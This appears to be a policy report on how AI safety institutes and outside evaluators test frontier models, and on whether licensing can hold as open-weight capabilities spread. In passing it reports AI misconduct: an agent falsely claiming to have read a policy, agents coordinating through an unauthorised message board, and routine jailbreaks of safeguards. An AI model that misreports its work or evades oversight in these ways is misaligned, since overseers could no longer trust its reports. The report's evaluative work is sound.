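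Automated grading was also less reliable for agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement with human graders of about 23% for one grading model and 28% for the other. The models were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request for an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both models were stricter than the human graders.

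In the hacking part, two open-weight models tried to break into systems or crack codes to find a hidden string. Each had ten attempts at every task. The institutes varied the settings to see which ones mattered, and most had little effect. For example, doubling the amount of text a model could produce hardly improved its success.

Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which ruined four out of ten attempts. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have worked around most of these faults, but the faults could still have made the tested models look weaker than they were.

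Six institutes ran or analysed the hacking tests, and an error still got into the report. In two of its analyses, Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, but the recommendations give this result for Model F. The mistake is minor, but it shows that adding participants does not ensure that anyone checks the final text.

### Singapore and South Korea compare notes

Two members working on their own ran the best test of whether one country could rely on another's results. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes each tested three models on the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios to see whether agents would leak sensitive data during ordinary work. Each institute ran every scenario ten times per model, making 660 runs in all. In one run, an agent could not open its company's data-sharing policy, claimed to have read it, and followed a policy it had made up.

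Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model met every safety condition.

| Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A: larger, closed | 57% | 35% |
| B: larger, open-weight | 36% | 14% |
| C: smaller, open-weight | 14% | 3% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their percentages differed widely. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the test set-up and in the software around each agent. Under a law requiring agents to be fully safe in at least half their runs, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea.

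This is a serious problem for mutual recognition. The two institutes designed the scenarios together and were trying to produce comparable results, so results from two governments that had only agreed to accept each other's certificates would probably differ more. For now, another country's tests show more reliably which of two models is safer than whether either is safe enough.

Having learned from the Farsi problem, the two institutes marked a safety condition as not applicable, rather than safe, if the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked something. This applied to 82% of the conditions for Model C in South Korea's runs. Counting such conditions as safe might have made the least capable model look like the safest.

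### Principles for evaluators

In February 2026 the Network published eight principles that its members had agreed on after the San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for and choose settings that fit that purpose. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report each evaluation separately, and write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. They should check their results for errors, for example by reading transcripts. They should also estimate uncertainty, make test conditions realistic, and consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures.

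Few evaluators would object to any of this. The members and companies found it harder to agree on five questions:

- whether every test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm
- what to do first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish about dangerous abilities
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, and not only the model inside it

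France's institute later advised on setting priorities for testing. According to UK AISI's summary, it recommends first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with tests that need few resources and show where a closer look is worthwhile. By that standard, the joint exercises were useful to testers, who changed their methods, but less useful to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

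The Network (NAAIMES) published its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance addresses some of the problems from the exercises. It says that evaluators comparing models should always grade them in the same way, but may give each model different instructions to find out the most it can do. It also recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample, which looks like its most important advice after the Japanese results.

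The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It excludes red-teaming, agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, so it omits most of the tests that would matter for Heron. It also leaves out how to interpret results, one of the Network's four founding priorities. The members plan to turn to agents next.

### What the Network has not tried

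None of the three exercises is known to have used an unreleased model. The first two exercises and the hacking tests used only open-weight models, which nobody could have recalled whatever the testers found. Britain's AISI tests unreleased models, but under its own agreements with developers. There is no sign that a joint exercise has delayed a release or changed its terms.

The reports also anonymize the models' results. Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but do not identify which had the weaker safeguards, so a Kenyan business could not use the results to choose between them. Anonymity probably makes developers and institutes more willing to take part, and it suits an exercise about methods, but a regulator would need to know which model produced which results.

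The most important gap in participation is that the American institute's testers, who know the leading American models well, did not take part in either of the two larger exercises. American officials did attend the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), and the hacking tests still used code that the American institute had written.

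Joint work has also been slow. The Network presented the second exercise in February 2025 but did not publish the full report until June, whereas the American government cleared GPT-5.6 in 13 days. Some of the delay came from translation and human grading, the tasks where international cooperation was most useful. The institutes could prepare for both by keeping a bank of translated private questions and a list of trained graders in each country, but they would still have to run and grade the tests within weeks. UK AISI described no fourth exercise when it reported on the Network's meeting in July 2026, a year after the third exercise.

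More importantly, the exercises did not test the main argument for having many testers. In the second exercise, and in the leaks and fraud part of the third, Singapore ran most of the tests while other members translated prompts and graded answers. This division of work is sensible, but it amounts to one testing programme with many contributors. The earlier calculation, in which ten teams found Heron's flaw 89% of the time, assumed that each team searched on its own.

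The Network could test that assumption fairly cheaply. It could give two institutes the same model, let them attack it for a month without talking to each other, and then compare the flaws they found. Suppose one team found 20 flaws and the other 15, with five on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so if the teams were independent and every flaw was equally easy to find, it found about a quarter of all the flaws. The total would then be about 60, of which the two teams together found 30, and a third team would be well worth adding. But if 14 of the second team's 15 flaws were already on the first team's list, the estimated total would be about 21, and a third team would have almost nothing left to find.

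## Who gets to test models before release

Two members of the International Network have tested unreleased models together, though the Network's own joint exercises are not known to have used one. In the autumn of 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, which covered biology, hacking and software development, and they published joint reports in November and December. In the American team's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model. Both teams found they could routinely get round Claude's built-in safeguards.

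The institutes had little time for testing and no power to stop either release. The arrangement depended on both companies and both governments supporting it, and in September 2026 the American government began to reconsider.

### The White House asks to go first

In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AISI test it first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall. On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier.

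In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) relays two reasons a senior American official gave Politico for the US reviewing models first. The government wanted American systems to be secure before partners got the models, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

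The security reason justifies some delay, because American companies need a few weeks' head start to repair their software before a powerful hacking model spreads. It is a weak reason to keep out an allied institute that looks for dangers in order to report them. The official's claim about past policy is also hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when British testers helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. American agencies may have seen Fable first and then given the British access. If so, the September request mainly made the British wait longer. The June executive order allows American agencies up to 30 days with a model, so foreign testers who had to wait for them to finish might get it just before its release, or afterwards.

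Britain had its own security reasons for wanting access. The heads of its intelligence agencies had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists were using AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government was also planning to use frontier AI to defend its own departments. Without early access, it would have had to rely on assurances from American companies and officials when choosing those models.

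On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had backed down after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The two newspaper reports are 17 days apart, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 two weeks before the first, so AISI probably lost access for at least a month. AISI has no legal right to test anyone's model, so another request from Washington could interrupt its access again.

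### AISI's results for two OpenAI models

On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models compromised the range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, unaided in every run they completed. The network was hardened and AISI had not planted any way to break in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Only in April had Claude Mythos Preview become the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network.

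AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking ability.

### What each kind of access reveals

A test like that needs a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot get. A foreign institute with only the public interface has to wait for the release before it can test whether Heron could attack a power grid. Heron then refuses many of its requests, and limits on prompts per customer may leave it with too few answers for sound statistics. This kind of testing creates almost no new security risk, because everyone else has the same access. But any danger it finds comes too late to influence the decision to release Heron.

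The developer could instead offer early access to a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters around it. The institute can then measure what Heron can do. If it can also read Heron's raw step-by-step reasoning, it has a better chance of telling whether Heron was unable to do a task or held back. Heron's weights stay on the developer's servers. The main danger is that someone who steals the institute's password, or a dishonest tester who misuses it, gets a hacking tool that never refuses requests.

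*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls all of this black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With grey-box access, the tester can also retrain the model on new data and see some of its internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. These probabilities can save a lot of work. If Heron gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is. With white-box access, the tester can examine and change the signals inside the model. This is the best way to look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

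Deeper access also reveals more about how the developer built the model. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and in extreme cases a tester with white-box access might reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce this risk by letting testers run the deeper tests through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave the company. They would reserve the deepest access for large jumps in capability, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. Under a licensing regime, the second condition would apply to every model, so an authority that followed their advice would routinely need white-box access.

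Testers also need time. The European code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, a team can run tests it already has, but it has little time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But during a longer test, the developer may change the model while the testers are still testing it.

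### Records and people

Some of the most important evidence about a company's models is in its internal records. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less confident in a private version of its risk report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version's central estimate was just below a factor of two, but Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

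The public statement was defensible, since a factor of 1.97 is less than two, but "about two" would have been more informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They could not have learned this by questioning Claude. But the records they relied on would also be very useful to a competitor, since such records can reveal how a company trains its models and what it plans to do next.

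Testers who work inside the company can notice things that nobody thought to send them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model staff use. An outside tester could give Heron a perfect score without learning that nobody was reading the monitoring alerts.

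On-site access helps outside investigators less if the company decides what they can investigate. After the break-in, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They learned a good deal about how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. But as METR (2026) explains, the investigation focused mostly on one week in July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's own investigation.

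### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have had longer stays at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the evidence behind them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish what they can and give their conclusions. A month later OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

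The terms differ considerably. The table leaves out Goodfire and METR's work at OpenAI. OpenAI can redact confidential information from all four assessors' reports and ask the assessors to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
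| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and a workspace | Limited to agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records |
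| Publication | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | Public reports, which can explain the limits on the work | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access during the work, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

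The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term in the agreement. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and some of the worst known incidents have involved models that were not yet on sale. If Transluce finds that this model deceives its developers, it can tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public. OpenAI has a plausible commercial reason for keeping unreleased models secret, but it could have asked for redactions or a delay until release instead of a ban.

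Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list, which could easily discourage employees from raising concerns. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably concludes that the four groups are good choices and that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

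Anthropic's terms are better, but they still let the company keep much of the evidence from the public. On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

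Anthropic's reason is respectable, since instructions for speeding up AI research would be dangerous in a rival's hands. But the public ends up trusting METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, although it still depends on companies for access. Ajeya Cotra, who was one of the METR employees at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this isn't enough. Cotra thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditors to check companies against settled standards, and that researchers cannot develop those standards while the evidence stays hidden. On this view, companies would need to publish much more of the evidence even if trusted evaluators had already seen all of it.

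### What another tester adds, and what it risks

METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents that show how even a specialised evaluator can leak secrets. In March one of its researchers put an AI-written app online with a flaw that silently disabled the login check. An attacker found it and got an AI agent to reveal a key for using public models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR failed to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing. In May hackers, possibly seeking access to frontier models, probed METR's systems with heavy use of AI agents. At about the same time METR accidentally exposed a database containing some output from sensitive models. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited it.

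METR's internal barriers limited the damage, because the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to unreleased models. METR (2026) says that only the people evaluating a model can see its answers, and that everyone refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New employees practise deflecting awkward questions. METR hired a security lead after the incidents, and a new institute in a poorer country would need time and money to reach the same standard.

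Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. A foreign intelligence service that wanted Heron's weights would therefore probably attack the developer, which has them, before attacking a tester who could only send Heron questions. Testers are more attractive targets for thieves who want passwords for an unrestricted model or a list of working jailbreaks.

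A rough calculation shows why few testers should have deep access. Suppose, as before, that each independent team has a 20% chance of finding Heron's hidden flaw, and also a 2% chance (an illustrative figure) of leaking something serious.

| Number of teams | Chance that at least one finds the flaw | Chance of at least one serious leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 6% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
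| 10 | 89% | 18% |

The first team adds 20 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw and two to the chance of a leak. The tenth adds fewer than three points to the chance of finding the flaw and nearly two to the chance of a leak. Whether the tenth team is worth including depends on whether a leak would be worse than the flaw. If the teams tend to find the same problems, the value of each extra team falls faster than in the table. The figures also assume that all ten teams have equally deep access. If seven of them could only send prompts to a version of the model with its safeguards on, those seven would add much less risk but also find less.

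Extra testers need not delay a release if they all work at the same time, but the company's employees still have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this and using standard terms, so that the company doesn't have to negotiate a new contract with every group. A large developer could manage hosting testers easily, but a small one might struggle to host even three teams in the month before a launch.

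### Sharing less than the whole model

Companies could keep everything at one secure site and bring testers there. Other industries already do this with document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file a visitor opens. For Heron's developer, this solves much of the problem. It is less attractive to a foreign government, because the government may want to use classified questions about weapons or its own power grid and would have to run them on an American company's computers. A secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which neither side can see the other's data, could eventually protect both. For now, enclaves need everyone to be online at once, and tools of this kind are inefficient for very large computations.

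Vetting staff is easier. METR checks the backgrounds of people it hires, and OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on its premises. A company should be able to turn away someone with an obvious conflict of interest or a record of leaking secrets. But it could use the same power to turn away its toughest critics, so a government or another neutral body would be a better judge. National vetting would favour close allies. British officials already hold clearances that the US government understands, while a Kenyan tester might wait months for one and a Chinese tester would almost certainly never get one. Vetting could therefore widen access from one country to perhaps ten, but that would not be as international as supporters of broad participation want.

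Developers could also share test results without sharing the model. When METR evaluated one OpenAI model, the company confirmed only that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing to a thief, but gives the public very little to check. Measurements are more useful, as long as the testers describe their methods, and officials can withhold the working attacks. The American and British institutes did something like this in 2024, when they published scores but not instructions for getting round Claude's safeguards.

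Countries without access could also send in questions. Kenya's institute might write 200 prompts in Swahili about mobile payments and pass them to a vetted team with access to Heron. The team would run them and send the answers to Kenyan graders, with any dangerous details removed. Kenya would contribute its local knowledge without having access to an unrestricted model, and the developer would have no extra visitors to supervise. The main limitation is that Kenyan testers could not follow up on suspicious answers themselves, and red teams often find the worst problems by following up. They would have to ask the vetted team to try again and trust it to be thorough.

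This arrangement would work better if at least two vetted teams came from different countries, so that one could check the other. AISI is the obvious candidate for the second team, but the September request would have prevented it from checking on time. The US government could keep its own review and still solve this problem by agreeing in writing to let a short list of foreign testers start on the same day as its agencies. If officials feared leaks, they could require those testers to work at a secure site in the United States until American companies had repaired their systems.

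## Whether a licence can hold as capabilities spread

The strongest practical objection to licensing is that secure sites and vetted testers protect Heron only until somebody else builds a model with the same capabilities. If an unlicensed developer does this within months and publishes the weights, the licence will have achieved only a short delay while burdening the companies that obeyed it.

### The 2023 argument

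Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) point out in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule, so the government has to find unlicensed training runs, perhaps by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computing. But the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling as chips and algorithms improve. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. The know-how was also spreading. Falcon, one of the best open language models at the time, needed 384 chips for 60 days, or about $800,000 at the lowest rental price they quote.

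As costs fall, more people can afford to train the model, and the government has to watch smaller computing jobs in more countries, until there are too many developers to police. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time". They also worried that a flaw in one dominant model would expose thousands of products at once. They preferred that a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits develop and evaluate the best models.

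Their conclusion has held up better than their reasoning. Frontier training has become so expensive that hardly anyone can afford it, but a small group of well-funded companies trains models that are nearly as good and gives the weights away. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI to American security, counted at least seven such developers in China. The newsletter Interconnects AI contrasts a crowded open-weight market with four substantive providers of closed models.

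These seven companies answer to Beijing, which has no obvious reason to enforce an American licence, though a government could easily police seven companies in its own territory. Once they publish their weights, there is no limit on how many people can use them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

### How far behind the open models are

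On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a broad index of benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because Kimi's score stayed the same. Companies may have had equally good closed models for some time before releasing them, so their real lead could be longer.

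Hacking ability seems to have spread more slowly. In October, Barry of Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

The British and American institutes have made their own estimates, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and an assessment CAISI (2026) published in July.

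| Measured by | Open-weight model | General gap | Hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December | |
| Epoch AI | The best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |

The two headline figures differ partly because they are for different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's comparison, so its three-month gap doesn't apply to GLM-5.3. The gap also depends on the kind of task. GLM-5.2 did as well as a four-month-old closed model on short hacking exercises, but on a long attack against a simulated company network it got only as far as a model nearly seven months old. Open models may be worse at planning over many hours than at the individual steps.

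Sudden jumps at the frontier can also widen the gap. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a follower cannot match such a jump, its lag grows by a day every day, even if it is improving quickly. The measured gap also depends on the benchmark, since developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones.

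None of this shows that hacking is inherently harder to copy, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. AISI also warns against generalising its results to other capabilities, so a regulator worried about pathogens could not assume a similar delay.

The general gap shows no clear sign of closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind this December. The hacking gap may be narrowing, since AISI measured it at six to ten months for most of 2025. On either measure, Narayanan and Kapoor were generous in estimating that licensing could hold for a few years.

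### How long a threshold lasts

A compute threshold covers a dangerous capability only while developers need more computing than the threshold to reach it. Suppose reaching the capability initially takes C operations, the threshold is T, and the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year. The threshold then covers the capability for log(C/T) ÷ log(r) years.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. The compute needed to train the image classifiers in the 2023 argument fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. At that rate, a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained below the 10^26 threshold used in California and South Korea after about three years, and below the EU's 10^25 threshold after about seven.

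The actual spread was much faster. Within 29 days of Grok 4's release, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability. GPT-5 was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so a developer could already reach Grok 4's level while staying below California's threshold. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, passed Grok 4's score 202 days after that model's release. It used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

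These figures are rough. Epoch AI labels its computing estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the three scores are so close that their margins of error overlap. The comparison also mixes the fall over time in the computing needed with differences between companies. xAI may have used far more computing than it needed, and followers can study a leader's published methods or train on its model's answers (distillation). But a threshold has to account for the route to a capability that needs the least computing, whatever the reason.

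A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but a lower threshold would cover weak, inefficient models and still miss some strong ones. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would have covered Kimi K2.5, but also the original GPT-4, which used more computing and scored 22 points lower. It would have missed DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored within two points of Kimi on slightly less computing.

The licensing threshold could instead rise as frontier capabilities advance. That would keep the number of licensed developers small and let the authority focus on new dangers, but older capabilities would stop requiring a licence just as they became cheap to develop. Raising the threshold is reasonable only if defences against those older capabilities are adequate by then.

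Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to cover companies works better against the first half of the problem. OpenAI spends so much on research that the rule would cover GPT-5 no matter how little computing power was used to train it. But the rule does nothing about a follower in another country.

Thresholds also have to count all of a model's training. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Yet Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). A rule that counted only the first big training run would have treated the two models as equally dangerous.

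### What a few months are worth

Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence only has to keep a capability away from criminals long enough for defenders to prepare. AISI values the gap between closed and open models for this reason.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made the question of restricting Claude Mythos irrelevant. That was premature. A month later, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best closed models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

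By September the lead was much smaller. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had five months earlier, and that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look reckless, but it also conceded that its own lead had lasted only about five months. During that time, the trusted partners it had chosen for Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

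Finding a flaw protects no one until the fix reaches users. Many software projects publish the corrected code before they ship the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. If defenders use their head start to publish thousands of corrections, they also help attackers find those flaws. A few extra months help a company that updates its software overnight much more than a hospital that updates twice a year.

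A licence also doesn't automatically lengthen the head start. Suppose Heron is ready on 1 January and a Chinese developer will publish an equally good model 93 days later. If an American authority reviews Heron for 60 days, defenders who have it during the review keep the full 93-day head start, but the rest of the public gets only 33 days. If the Chinese developer depends on copying Heron's answers, the review delays its model too, and the public still gets 93 days, starting after the review. The outcome depends on how much followers copy, which nobody outside those companies knows.

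### Computing as the remaining bottleneck

Another reply is that very large training runs are still rare and need enough chips to be noticed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If each site used all its chips for one training run, a job that took 30 days at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger.

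Efficiency can make up most of that difference. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later with a similar score. With an 11-fold saving, the 14 months shrink to about 38 days. The chip shortage probably makes it hard for Chinese companies to lead, but they still follow closely.

By a rough calculation, monitors would have to notice training runs that use only a few thousand chips. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training Grok 4 in 60 days would take about 240,000 chips, and training Kimi K2.5 in the same time would take about 2,800. The 1,000-chip threshold in the unsigned 2023 licensing proposal would have covered both. But far more organisations can assemble 2,800 chips than 240,000, and American inspectors cannot reach those already in China.

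Belfield's chip agreement relies on exports because the supply of chips is easier to control than their use. The agreement could limit how many such clusters a country adds, although each improvement in efficiency lets the existing ones do more. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At list prices, the Claude model cost $12.50 a task and the DeepSeek model cost 28 cents.

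### Testing models that nobody can recall

Open weights make a model easier to test but make it harder to act on the results. Testers need no invitation, can remove the safeguards to see what the model can do, and can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. But if a test finds a problem, no authority can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The American government has tested Chinese models on this basis. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later. It found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its safeguards let it help users develop attacks. The safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested, but this is only mildly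 reassuring because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

CAISI and AISI had a better opportunity to assess Kimi K3, which Moonshot put online on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. The preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) appeared on 23 July. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

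The institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark. Still, they issued a public warning four days before the weights were due. Security teams could use it even though neither government could stop the release.

GLM-5.3 had many more testers. Within eleven weeks of its announcement on 14 August, CAISI, Anthropic, Epoch AI, the Japanese institute and the security firm Irregular had published results. Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Supporters of broad participation want many independent teams to examine the same model, and these teams did so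 without any agreement. However, they mostly measured the same ability, and did so too late to affect the release.

### Legal limits on published weights

A government could try to restrict the weights themselves. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, but American export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can already download, which makes published weights a poor one.

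The constitutional obstacles are considerable too. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. The Court's reasoning in its January 2025 TikTok decision would not easily support such regulation. The Court upheld a law that made TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or leave the American market, largely because of the data the app could pass to China. A copy of GLM-5.3 on an American company's own server need not send anything to Z.ai.

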